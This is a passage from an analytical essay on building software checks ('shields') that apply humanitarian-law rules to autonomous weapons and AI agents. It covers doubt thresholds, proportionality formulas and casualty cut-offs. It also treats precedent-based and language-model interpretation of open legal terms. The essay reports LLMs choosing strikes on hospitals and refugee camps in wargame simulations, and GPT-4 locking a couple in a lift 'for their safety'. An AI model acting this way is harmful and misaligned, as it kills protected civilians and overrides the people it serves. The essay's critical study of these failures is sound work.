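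### How much doubt is too much

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that a place normally used by civilians, such as a house, school or place of worship, is not contributing to military action.

The default is easy to program. A shield can treat everyone as protected until the evidence establishes otherwise, like the default for abandoned babies in the British Nationality Act. The governor similarly refuses to attack a target that scores below its threshold. But the Protocol does not define "doubt", so someone has to choose the threshold, as with the risk of entering the park. With a threshold of 0.9, the chance of hitting a protected person could be as high as one in ten, even if the scores are well calibrated.

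The ICRC asks for the certainty that people can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake might do to the attacking forces or to civilians. It does not think the standard can be as strict as in a criminal trial. On this view, the required certainty can change during a mission. A guard with seconds to react to a car speeding toward a checkpoint may have to act with less certainty than a drone crew that can watch a house for another day. But the governor's threshold stays where someone set it before take-off. A designer could make it rise when more time is available, but would have to choose how quickly it rises.

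Boulanin and colleagues report that opponents of automation regard the presumption as hard to program because doubt depends heavily on context. The presumption also covers doubt about the law, which makes it harder still to program. The ICRC applies it when it is unclear whether a civilian's conduct qualifies as direct participation. A camera might establish with 99% certainty that a woman in a workshop is assembling a bomb, but her legal status would still be doubtful if experts disagreed about whether bomb-making qualifies. The certainty score does not measure that disagreement, so lawyers would have to mark contested categories separately for the shield. It would then have to treat the woman as protected or refer the case to a person.

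### Language models choosing targets

The governor's designers worried about a control program that attacked every enemy it identified. Armed forces are now considering language models for planning, and these can propose plainly unlawful targets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 for each model, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Each simulation had six fictional nations, all run by the same model. On each of 14 turns, every nation chose up to three actions from a list of 30, including diplomacy, cyber operations and strikes.

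Five of the actions were strikes on civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Another five were strikes on "dual-use" targets, such as a bridge or a power station, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
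|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

In each simulation, six nations can each take three actions on each of 14 turns, or 252 actions in total, so even Llama chose civilian strikes only about 1.4% of the time. That is still an alarming rate for bombing hospitals and refugee camps. Llama and Gemini differed in the number of civilian strikes by a statistically significant amount, but GPT-4o did not differ significantly from either. The number of civilian strikes varied little by region.

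The strikes also became more harmful as the simulations went on. Drinkall assigned each civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, based on the average of three historical events. The mean per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These values are useful for comparing models, but they are poor forecasts of real deaths because they ignore details such as warnings and the time of day. The study also had no human players for comparison, and newer models or versions adapted for military use may behave differently.

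A simple shield that removed five actions from the menu would have stopped every civilian strike in these simulations. The menu already labelled the targets, so the models had no unlabelled building to misidentify. An outside check like this is worth having when a model chooses a target that its own instructions describe as a hospital.

The dual-use strikes were far more common, and no such list could determine whether their targets were lawful. The law of war has no dual-use category, so a railway station is either a military objective or a civilian object, depending on its contribution to military action and the advantage of destroying it at the time. The shield had neither fact because the menu described the target only as a "railway station".

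## Proportionality: turning a judgment of excess into arithmetic

Suppose an intelligence officer supplies the facts missing from the menu. Enemy troop trains leave from the railway station tonight, and destroying it would delay an offensive by two days. The station is therefore a military objective, but about twelve civilians will probably be in the ticket hall. The commander must decide whether their deaths would be "excessive" in relation to the delay, and Additional Protocol I sets no numerical threshold. A shield that applies the rule without referring the decision to a person needs a threshold or an equivalent table.

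### A table and a taxi

The ethical governor that Arkin and his colleagues built uses a table to decide whether an attack may go ahead, based on the target's "military necessity", meaning its priority, and the expected civilian harm. Someone rates the necessity from 1 to 5, and the software classes the harm as none, low, medium or high.

| Military necessity of the target | Most civilian harm the table permits |
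|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin and his colleagues call these values purely hypothetical, so it would be unfair to criticize the entries as if an army had adopted them. But the table's form also matters, because its top category, "High", has no upper limit, so no attack on a level-5 target can ever fail the test. The Protocol makes no such exception for important targets.

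The necessity level also depends on the target alone, regardless of how likely the attack is to succeed. In the governor's sample data, a chain gun has a 2% chance of neutralizing a small convoy and a 500-pound bomb has a 90% chance. Both weapons fall in the same row of the table, although the expected advantage of an attack that will almost certainly fail is small.

In one demonstration, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor rejects a release point from which the bomb would damage the hospital, and chooses one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The mission's necessity level is 2, which permits only low harm, so "low" must cover the loss of a taxi and its passengers. Arkin and his colleagues call the necessity "relatively low" when they introduce the scenario, but "moderate" when they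 explain the choice of release point. On a five-level scale, moderate would naturally mean 3, and the table would then permit medium harm.

The table is easier to review than the formulas that followed it. It gives a yes or a no for each of twenty combinations of necessity and harm, so a military lawyer could read them all in a minute and object to any one.

### A ratio and a weight formula

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers (2022), in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, replaced the levels with numbers. They sketched a targeting system that follows the steps a commander takes before an attack, and reduced proportionality to one line:

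lawful if incidental harm / military advantage ≤ p

Here p is the highest ratio of harm to advantage that is not excessive. If p is 2, an attack with an expected harm score of 6 and an advantage score of 4 is lawful, because the ratio is 1.5. If the harm score rises to 9, the ratio is 2.25 and the attack becomes unlawful.

A ratio test sets no upper limit on harm. If one unit of harm is acceptable for one unit of advantage, a thousand units are acceptable for a thousand. Lawyers disagree about whether there should be a limit. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol says that incidental losses should never be extensive, while many military lawyers think a large enough advantage can justify extensive losses. Using a ratio test means assuming the second view without having argued for it.

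Constitutional courts face a similar problem when a law protects one interest by restricting another. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy set out their reasoning as a "weight formula" in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003):

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

For each of the two principles, I is how seriously the decision would affect it, A is its abstract importance, and R is how reliable the factual assumptions are. Alexy scores a light, moderate or serious effect as 1, 2 or 4, and reliability as 1, ½ or ¼. The first principle prevails if W is above 1, and the second if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, the principles are tied and Alexy leaves the decision to the legislature. One of his examples is compulsory health warnings on cigarettes. The first principle is the producers' freedom to trade, which the warnings restrict only lightly, and the second is health, to which the danger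 is serious. With everything else equal, W is ¼, so the warnings are justified.

For the station, suppose the deaths are serious and nearly certain (4 × 1), while the delay to the offensive is serious but only plausible (4 × ½). If the abstract weights are equal, W is 2 and the harm outweighs the advantage. But this doesn't yet make the harm excessive, because lawyers commonly read "excessive" as a significant imbalance, and the formula sets no threshold for significance. Treating the abstract weights as equal is also a decision, since no constitution ranks civilian lives against the delay of an offensive.

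The scale affects the result too. If the harm is moderate and certain, and the advantage is serious but only plausible, Alexy's scores give 2 / (4 × ½) = 1, a tie. Scoring the three grades as 1, 2 and 3 would give 2 / (3 × ½) = 1.33, and the harm would outweigh the advantage. Both scales put the grades in the same order, and nothing in the law favours one over the other.

This matters more for a shield than for a judge. Alexy's formula is a way to lay out an argument, and a judge who scores an interference as 4 still has to explain why it is serious, whereas a shield would receive only the score.

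### A formula that penalizes advantage

The same three researchers published a fuller version of their system a year later. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, no longer score harm directly. They score a "civilian value", which covers civilians' lives, health and property, and which they describe as inversely proportional to harm. Their prose still states the rule correctly, as a ban on attacks whose harm is excessive for the advantage gained. But the printed formula passes an attack if:

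advantage ≤ p × civilian value

Read literally, this is a different test. Let p be 1 and let civilian value be 10 / harm, and compare four attacks:

| Advantage | Harm | Civilian value | 2022 test: harm / advantage ≤ 1 | 2023 test: advantage ≤ civilian value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 5 | Lawful (0.25) | Fails |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Unlawful (5) | Passes |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | Lawful (1) | Passes |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | Unlawful (2) | Fails |

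The 2023 formula rejects an attack that gains a great deal for little harm, and passes one that gains almost nothing for considerable harm. To find the form that matches the 2022 test, start from harm / advantage ≤ p and replace harm with 10 / civilian value:

10 / (civilian value × advantage) ≤ p

advantage × civilian value ≥ 10 / p

With p at 1, the product must be at least 10. The products for the four attacks are 40, 2, 10 and 5, so the first and third pass, as they did in 2022. A few lines below, Zurek and colleagues correctly multiply the two quantities in their next formula, which picks the option with the least harm for its advantage. The error in the earlier formula probably arose when they replaced harm with a quantity that falls as harm rises.

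A programmer could easily miss this fault, because the two tests agree on the last two attacks in the table. Raising the harm would not expose it either. With advantage at 1, the 2023 formula passes attacks up to a harm of 10 and rejects the rest, which looks right apart from the generous limit. The fault appears only when someone raises the advantage. An attack with a harm of 2 passes while its advantage is 5 or less, but fails when the advantage is higher. Even without agreement about what "excessive" means, a useful check for any encoding of proportionality is that more advantage, with the same harm, must never turn a lawful attack into an unlawful one.

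The rest of the system could hide the fault for some time, because an attack has to pass every legal test before the system offers it to the commander. If the first two attacks in the table are the only options, the least-harm formula keeps only the first and the proportionality formula keeps only the second, so the system rejects both. An observer might see this as good caution. But if the second attack is the only option, it passes both tests, and only the minimum scores the commander set for the mission could stop it.

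Encodings of a simpler norm have similar problems. Article 57(3) of the Protocol applies when a commander can choose between several targets that offer a "similar" military advantage, and requires the commander to choose the one that is likely to endanger civilians least. The 2022 formula selects target x if the advantages are similar and x causes less harm, and otherwise selects y. It therefore also selects y whenever the advantages differ, a case the article does not address. If x offers an advantage of 8 for a harm of 1, and y an advantage of 2 for a harm of 9, a program that followed the formula literally would select y.

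The 2023 version removes that branch but changes "similar" to exactly equal. Scores from a learned model are long decimals that almost never match, so the filter would hardly ever reject anything. For example, a target with an advantage of 8.01 and a harm of 20 would survive the comparison with one that has an advantage of 8.00 and a harm of 2.

These errors appear in two papers that describe a design, and the people building a weapon would presumably test it much harder. But the specialists who made the errors understood the law and stated it correctly in the same papers, one of which appeared in a journal.

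### What averaging does

Nobody knows an attack's results beforehand, so the 2023 system uses expected values. It multiplies the score of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Using expected values creates a further problem, even with the corrected formula.

Suppose an attack has an advantage of 4 and is equally likely to cause a harm of 1 or 10. The expected harm is 5.5, so the ratio of harm to advantage is 5.5 / 4 = 1.375, and with p at 1 the attack is unlawful. Converting each harm to a civilian value of 10 / harm before averaging gives 10 or 1, which also averages 5.5. Advantage times average civilian value is then 4 × 5.5 = 22, well above 10, and the attack passes. The results differ because the average of 10 / harm is always at least as large as 10 divided by the average harm, so converting first can only favour the attack.

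An attack that harms nobody causes a bigger problem, because 10 / 0 is undefined. If a program treats the result as infinite, an attack with a 10% chance of harming nobody has an infinite expected civilian value, and it passes whatever happens in the other 90% of cases. A programmer can avoid this by averaging the harm before converting it, or by choosing another conversion. Zurek and colleagues leave the exact conversion open, so the programmer would have to notice the problem.

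The system also ignores results that have no "reasonable chance" of occurring, and someone has to set that cut-off. If the station has a 2% chance of containing hidden ammunition that would explode and kill 300 people, this adds six expected deaths, but a system with a 5% cut-off would not count them. The Protocol covers harm that "may be expected", which arguably excludes remote possibilities, but a commander who had been told about this risk would be unlikely to ignore it.

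### Where the numbers come from

Zurek and colleagues say the "key difficulty" is evaluating what each possible outcome would mean for military advantage and for civilians, rather than doing the arithmetic. They suggest two ways to score outcomes. Experts could write a formula based on the weapon and the numbers of soldiers, civilians and buildings. Alternatively, people could score descriptions of many possible outcomes, and a model trained on their answers would then score new ones.

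The value of p can't be interpreted without those scores. If one army's annotators rate harm from 0 to 10 and another's rate the same outcomes from 0 to 100, with advantage scored identically, then p = 1 is ten times stricter in the second army. A lawyer who approved p without studying the annotations would not know how strict a limit she had approved. Neither paper gives p a value. Zurek and colleagues suggest that a framework of relevant factors might help researchers infer the weights from many past cases, but those weights would carry over any mistakes the commanders made in those cases.

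The annotators would have to answer questions that the law leaves open. Everyone agrees that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but as Zurek and colleagues point out, people disagree on whether destroying a museum and its art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside, or whether a health worker's death is graver than a farmer's. If three officers score the loss of the museum at 2, 4 and 9, a model trained on the average learns 5, a score none of them gave.

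The design makes this hard to see afterwards. Zurek and colleagues want the legal tests to be explicit so that investigators can check them, but they would allow less transparent methods, such as neural networks, to produce the scores. After a strike on the station, an investigator could confirm that 5.9 divided by 3 is less than 2 but might never learn why twelve people in a ticket hall were scored at 5.9. Zurek and colleagues ask whether the annotators' indirect influence counts as human control over the weapon, and leave the question for later research.

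More recent work has trained the whole judgment instead of the scores. Maathuis's *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* describes a decision aid that learns by trial and error to classify an attack from four features. Injuries, deaths and military advantage can each be low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is either present or absent, giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible situations. In training, the program receives a situation, labels it "proportional" or "disproportional", and gains 10 points if the label matches an expert rule or loses 10 otherwise.

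The program reached 100% accuracy, agreeing with the expert rule in all 54 situations. It had been trained on the same situations, so it had in effect copied a table somewhat longer than Arkin's. The result is not evidence that the rule is good law. The learning also added nothing a lookup could not do, since the rule already gave an answer for every situation. Maathuis proposes to add incomplete and noisy information next, where learning could be more useful.

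A second version of the rule counts psychological harm as injury, which reduces the number of situations classed as proportional from 34 to 32. Lawyers still argue about how far "injury to civilians" includes mental harm, but choosing a version of the rule settles that question for the classification. In another paper, Maathuis (2026) criticizes existing decision aids for often treating proportionality as a static threshold or a linear trade-off, when the judgment changes over time and from place to place.

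### Twelve lives and two days

A more basic objection is that no scoring method could be right, because lives and military advantage have no common unit. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. Joseph Raz described a sign of incommensurability in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Neither option seems better than the other, yet a small improvement to one does not make it the better option, as it would if the two had been exactly equal. The commander may be unable to say whether a two-day delay is worth twelve lives, and learning that only eleven people are in the ticket hall may bring her no closer to an answer. A ratio cannot represent her position, because at the limit it sets, one life more or less always decides the case.

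The usual reply is that commanders compare civilian harm with military advantage anyway, because the law requires it. Some of these comparisons are easy and need no common unit. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal's prosecutor gave two examples. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because the people in it are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may strike an ammunition dump even though a farmer is ploughing nearby.

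A commander's decisions also put limits on p. If she approves a harm of 2 for an advantage of 8 and refuses a harm of 5 for an advantage of 1, her p is between 0.25 and 5. Further decisions may narrow the range or contradict each other. Suppose she approves a harm of 6 for an advantage of 4, then refuses a harm of 5 for the same advantage because the victims would be schoolchildren. No value of p fits both decisions. She may be inconsistent, or the scores may omit something she was right to consider. The reply shows that people can compare lives with military advantage, but a shield also requires that they do so at a fixed rate.

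Taylor Woodcock, a researcher in international law, wrote *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022) with Zurek and two others. The paper presents a model for weighing expected harm against advantage and raises legal and ethical doubts about its use, according to the Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022). The Asser Institute (2023) reports that by the end of 2023 she had concluded that decision aids are unfit for proportionality assessments. Her main reason is that these assessments require weighing human lives against military gain. She also cites biased data, unreliability in complex surroundings and the difficulty of explaining the output.

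The first three reasons concern the technology of 2023 and will weaken as it improves. The last does not depend on how good the software is. It is also the hardest to test, because a program can produce a weighing and reasons for it when no one has agreed that a program should decide.

Gunneflo and Noll (2023), in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, trace part of the problem to the law. In their account, proportionality and AI decision support fit together well because both rest on cost-benefit analysis and encourage people to turn the world into data. They seem right about why the pairing is attractive. A norm that bans harm "in relation to" an advantage looks like a fraction, so people are more likely to try to calculate it than a norm such as "good character".

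### The reasonable commander

Courts have a way to judge these decisions without fixing p. In *Prosecutor v. Galić* (2003), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers usually call this the "reasonable commander" test. Under it, a court considers what the commander knew or should have found out before the attack, not what became clear later. If the twelve people in the ticket hall turn out to be forty, that alone does not make the attack unlawful, but it might be unlawful if a drone had already filmed the forty and the commander neglected to check the footage.

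The test leaves room for disagreement. The committee on the Yugoslavia bombing doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh lives against military advantage in the same way, and expected even commanders to differ in close cases. Zurek and colleagues accept this, and give the example of an enemy high command meeting in a hotel full of civilians. Equally reasonable commanders could reach opposite conclusions about whether to bomb the hotel. A commander who approves the attack has to set out the expected advantage and harm and defend the balance as reasonable, but is not expected to put a number on each additional officer killed or civilian injured.

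A formula gives one answer even when the law would accept several. That need not be a fault, since an army may choose a strict p and apply it to everyone, so that its soldiers know what to expect. But an attack is not reasonable merely because it satisfies the formula. The court asks what a reasonable person would have concluded in those circumstances, and whoever chose p knew nothing about the hotel. The same commander might reasonably accept more risk to civilians when a relief column is about to be overrun than on a quiet front. The value assigned to military advantage could reflect some of that difference, if the annotators had considered it.

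The reasonable commander standard may also shift as armies adopt these tools. *The law of targeting's mechanisation and objectivisation* describes the standard as "relatively subjective", with considerable latitude for commanders, and finds that the law is evolving as armed forces use AI. If most armies used a calculated ratio, a court might begin to ask why a commander had departed from it, and the ratio would then influence the standard meant to assess it.

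### Casualty cut-offs

Armed forces used numerical limits long before anyone proposed putting them in a shield. The US military's "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" was the number of expected civilian deaths a commander could accept without higher approval. The value varied between operations. At zero, a commander needed higher approval for any strike expected to kill a civilian. Journalists and researchers have reported a value of 30 in Iraq.

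The cut-off determined who had to approve a strike, and its designers did not intend it to decide whether the strike was lawful. With a cut-off of 10, for example, a strike that would kill nine civilians along with one sentry stays below it but is very probably disproportionate, while a strike that would kill eleven civilians and destroy an army's headquarters exceeds it but may well be lawful.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that the number can still replace the legal judgment. Once commanders have a figure for deaths that need no special permission, they may treat everything below it as acceptable. Psychologists call this anchoring, where an initial number pulls later estimates towards it. An officer who would have hesitated at three deaths may not hesitate after seeing that ten are allowed. Dorsey cites an Israeli operator who told +972 Magazine that the army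 could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, killing 20 civilians in the process, "even without special permission". The operator also said that the principle of proportionality did not exist in practice.

The operator's account is one person's report, and it could describe an army that had decided to tolerate more deaths and used the number to carry out that decision. Anchoring would be a separate effect, which researchers could look for by giving officers the same case with cut-offs of 0, 10 and 30 and comparing how many approve the strike.

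Dorsey's longer article, *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), traces the habit to the Vietnam War, when the US military scored the security of Vietnamese hamlets using data on factors such as enemy presence and government control. The inputs were subjective and manipulated, so the scores looked better founded than they were. Later software for estimating civilian casualties often left out secondary explosions and the effects of losing a power or water supply. Dorsey worries that commanders come to treat the harm the software counts as all the harm there is. The Pentagon had dropped the cut-off from its doctrine by 2018, but she thinks that it still influences allied practice and that AI tools will spread the same way of thinking faster.

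She also argues that software will always lack the flexibility for such judgments, which is risky to predict when the technology changes so quickly. The history supports a narrower point that applies directly to shields. If a commander's screen shows a ratio of 1.4 against a limit of 2, the commander may treat the limit as permission, even if it is labelled a safeguard in the manual. This effect is separate from people's general tendency to defer to software.

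### Comparisons that need no exchange rate

A shield can sometimes compare two attacks without weighing lives against military advantage. Suppose the last passenger train leaves at midnight and the troop trains leave at four in the morning. Bombing the station at ten in the evening or at two in the morning would delay the offensive by two days, but at two the ticket hall would be nearly empty. The shield can reject the earlier attack without using p, because the later one offers at least as much advantage and causes less harm.

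This rule covers much of what Article 57 requires when choosing between targets and deciding when and how to attack. It is most reliable for comparing ways of attacking the same target, because their advantages are nearly the same and nobody has to score them. Someone still has to decide how close two advantages must be to count as equal, and whether the alternative is feasible. For example, waiting until two may give the enemy time to move air defences into place.

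The harm must also be lower in every respect. If one option would kill three people and the other would kill one but destroy a school, the shield cannot rank them without a figure for how many lives a school is worth. It should leave both options open and report the reason. This rule will settle fewer cases than a ratio would, but a lawyer could defend each of its refusals without mentioning a score.

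A shield can also safely block an attack if the planners expect civilian harm and no military advantage, since the harm would be excessive at any value of p. It can also safely block an attack if nobody has estimated the harm. An army may add a fixed ceiling on expected deaths, as long as it is labelled as policy in the shield's records and nobody treats a figure below the ceiling as proof that an attack is lawful.

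The commander's own decision may be the most useful thing to encode. Suppose she approves the strike for ten o'clock because the troop trains have been moved forward to eleven, and she records that she expects twelve deaths and a two-day delay. At half past nine, a late passenger train brings eighty people into the station. The shield can detect without p that the harm has risen and the advantage has not. It can then suspend the strike until she decides again, which fits the Article 57 duty to stop an attack that turns out to be disproportionate.

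Such a shield will sometimes stop a strike that she would have approved at the higher figure, and the troop trains may leave while it waits for her. If the number in the hall falls to five, her approval can stand, because if twelve deaths were not excessive for the same advantage, five are not either. The shield can apply these rules only if someone counts the people in the station again before the bomb falls.

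## Applying an open term without defining it: past cases and language models

A magistrate can decide whether the delivery robot is a vehicle without defining "vehicle" for every future machine. She can compare the robot with things that earlier courts let into parks or kept out, then read the bylaw and decide. A shield could try to do the same by comparing the robot with past cases, or by giving a language model the bylaw and a description of the robot and asking whether the robot is a vehicle.

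### Reasons for and against

In 1988, Marek Sergot, who had helped translate the British Nationality Act into Prolog, examined open-textured terms with the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon. In *Open Texture and Argumentation*, Bench-Capon explains their thinking with an imaginary benefit for pensioners whose homes are "hard to heat". A program can ask the user whether 23 Acacia Avenue is hard to heat, but the user's opinion has no legal authority. The answer depends on what courts have treated as important, and they may have held that any home with an occupant over eighty qualifies.

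Bench-Capon and Sergot wanted a program to derive arguments for and against applying the term "hard to heat" and leave the choice to the user. They refused to replace the term with a precise test, such as the size of the heating bill, because a court might not accept it. They also rejected fuzzy logic, which would give the term a degree of truth such as 0.7, because nobody could say where the numbers should come from.

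HYPO and CATO, two programs for US trade-secret disputes, built such arguments from precedents. One side cites a past case, the other side points out a difference or cites a case that went the other way, and the first side replies. Bench-Capon notes that these programs only present the arguments, so the user has to judge which one a court would accept. A delivery robot at the gate has no user to make that judgment, so its shield needs a rule for when a past case settles a new one.

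### Four cases at the park gate

The philosopher John Horty worked out such a rule from a proposal by Grant Lamond. On his account, a court that decides a case also ranks the reasons in it, and later courts must not contradict that ranking. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) illustrates this with the park bylaw. Suppose a court has ruled that a moped is a vehicle because it has a motor and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians, even though people ride it for recreation. The ruling ranks the motor and the dangerous speed above the recreational use. Suppose three more things then arrive at the park gate.

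| Case | Reason to call it a vehicle | Reason not to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moped | Motor and dangerous speed | Recreation | Vehicle (the court's ruling) |
| Motorized scooter | Motor and dangerous speed | Recreation | Vehicle, so it must stay out |
| Child's tricycle | None | Recreation | Not a vehicle, so it may enter |
| Ambulance | Motor and dangerous speed | Emergency use | Open |

The moped ruling ranked danger above recreation, so a court that let the scooter in would contradict it. The tricycle is an easy case even without the precedent, because there is no reason to call it a vehicle. The ambulance is as dangerous as the moped, but no court has yet weighed danger against an emergency. The next court may decide either way, and its decision will add that comparison to the ranking.

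An ambulance is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, so the doubt is about whether the bylaw should keep it out. Horty's method handles this doubt the same way as doubt about what "vehicle" means, although Schauer wanted people to distinguish the two. This is convenient for a shield, which needs only one procedure for both.

For a single precedent, the test has two conditions. Let R be the factors that the earlier court relied on. The new case must have the same outcome if:

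R ⊆ factors supporting that outcome in the new case

factors opposing it in the new case ⊆ factors opposing it in the precedent

The new case must contain everything the court relied on, and nothing favouring the other side that the court had not considered. The shield therefore has to store the court's reason as well as the facts and the outcome. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines a precedent as these three things.

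If nobody recorded the reason, the shield must count every supporting factor as relevant. It then applies the *a fortiori* rule, which requires the new case to be at least as strong as the old one in every respect. Suppose the moped was also noisy, and the scooter is electric and almost silent. If the court relied only on the motor and the speed, the scooter is still a vehicle, but the *a fortiori* rule leaves its case open because it lacks the noise. A shield trained only on outcomes therefore settles fewer cases than the courts have.

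The delivery robot has a motor but moves at walking pace, so the moped ruling does not settle its case. Suppose a magistrate admits it because its pace makes it harmless despite the motor. The shield can then admit any other motorized machine that moves at walking pace, unless there is a further reason to keep it out. A robot lawnmower is just as slow, but its blades are such a reason, so its case is open.

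These comparisons need no exchange rate between danger and convenience.

### Missing facts and conflicting rulings

Suppose a scooter approaches and the camera cannot show whether it has a speed limiter. The scooter must stay out if it has no limiter, but its case is open if it has one. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) describes two questions for a program to settle, called stability and relevance. Stability is whether any missing fact could still change the outcome. If one could, relevance is which facts to look for. The relevant fact here is whether the scooter has a limiter, not what colour it is. Once the shield establishes that there is no limiter, it need not check for noise, because the moped ruling already excludes the scooter and noise would only strengthen the case for exclusion.

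However, "dangerous speed" is itself open-textured. HYPO places factors like this on a scale. If courts have held that 45 km/h is dangerous in a park and 6 km/h is not, then 50 is dangerous and 4 is safe, but the cases don't settle whether 20 is dangerous. The method makes progress by replacing a question about vehicles with a narrower one about speed, but somebody still has to choose the factors and decide whether each one is present.

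Precedents can also conflict. Say one magistrate bans a moped, and another admits a second moped that is just as fast and even noisier. A third moped identical to the first must then be banned under the first ruling and admitted under the second. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a new dispute must go to the plaintiff under one precedent and to the defendant under another. A program can easily detect such a conflict, but it needs a further rule to resolve it, such as preferring the higher court or the later decision.

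Such rules can also conflict. Bench-Capon lists three principles for choosing between conflicting statutes: prefer the more specific, the more recent or the more authoritative one. These principles can favor different statutes, since a local bylaw is often more specific than a national statute but less authoritative. Henry Prakken, who studied conflicts between norms, at first always preferred the most specific argument, but later accepted that people could argue about which principle should come first.

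A precedent may also be wrong. Heydari and Leowald mention *Stewart v. Dutra Construction*, a US case about whether a dredge was a "vessel". An earlier ruling had held that a similar construction platform was not one, and the appeals court treated that ruling as decisive. In 2005, the Supreme Court reversed the decision and held that the dredge was a vessel. A shield that followed the earlier precedents perfectly would have given the wrong answer until someone updated its records after the reversal.

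### How many cases would be enough

Precedents settle few new cases when cases are compared on many factors. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers a set of 26 factors, which allows 2²⁶ (about 67 million) combinations. Almost any new case then differs from every old one in some way that a lawyer can use to avoid the precedent. The paper proposes splitting each case into separate issues and looking for precedents on each issue. Fewer than 150 precedents would then settle every possible combination.

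The park would need even fewer rulings if the council grouped its nine factors into three issues of three factors each, such as danger, nuisance and usefulness. Nine factors allow 512 combinations, but each issue has only eight. The council would need 24 rulings for the issues and eight more for how they combine, or 32 in total. This works only if the factors in one issue don't affect the others. For example, if noise matters more when a machine is also fast, because the noise frightens people into stepping the wrong way, the grouping would miss that.

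Heydari and Leowald expect the open part of the law to shrink as precedents accumulate. They are right as long as the factors stay the same, but new machines keep bringing new factors, and each one doubles the number of combinations. Precedents also accumulate only as fast as courts hear cases. A small town may get a ruling about its park once in several years, and very few courts have ruled on whether an attack was disproportionate, so a collection of precedents on "excessive" would be almost empty.

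### Asking a language model

*How Should AI Interpret Rules?* (2021) proposes that an AI system should act on the interpretation of a rule that has the best arguments behind it. Language models can now write such arguments. In the simplest design, the shield sends a model the text of the clause, a description of the scene and the action the agent proposes. The model returns a verdict, such as "allow", "block" or "uncertain", and an explanation. For the robot, it might return "block" with a paragraph about wheels and motors.

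Only the verdict controls the robot. The explanation helps anyone who reviews the decision later, but a model can write a convincing explanation that had no influence on its verdict. A tester can check by changing a fact the explanation relies on. If the model cites the motor but still returns "block" for a hand-pushed cart, the motor was probably not the reason.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 operated an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction. A passenger had mentioned a lockdown over a deadly virus. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety. It let them out only after a later prompt stated that time had passed. The words of the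 laws can support that reading, but most people would reject it at once.

*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports that surveys suggest most US federal judges use AI tools in some capacity. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether an insurance policy covered a man who had installed an in-ground trampoline. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking this assumes that there is one correct answer and that a capable model can reliably supply it. The first assumption is false by definition when an open-textured term is applied to a doubtful case, though most critics attack the second. A model that has to answer "allow" or "block" in such a case therefore makes a legal choice, even though its answer looks like a statement of fact.

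### Nine ways to ask

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models apply words as ordinary people do, using 138 imaginary insurance disputes, each of which about 30 people had already judged. In one, an accident damages the satellite navigation device in Steve's car, and the question is whether the device is a car "accessory". The researchers put every dispute to 15 models in nine wordings, from a plain "yes or no?" to asking whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered.

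Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. When the researchers asked the plain question, three of the models gave the same verdict in all 138 disputes, so the facts had no effect on the outcome.

GPT-4 was much steadier than those totals suggest, giving the same verdict in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 disputes. The awkward wordings caused much of the variation across all the models. When asked whether they disagreed that the person was covered, the models contradicted their own majority verdict 1,256 times out of 2,070, compared with 188 times for the plain yes-or-no question. They were probably mishandling the word "disagree" rather than changing their reading of "accessory".

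GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. On the plain question, it matched the majority of people in 83% of disputes, although the researchers chose the cut-off between yes and no to fit the human data. Always answering "covered" would have matched 61%. In one dispute where GPT-4 disagreed with the majority, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

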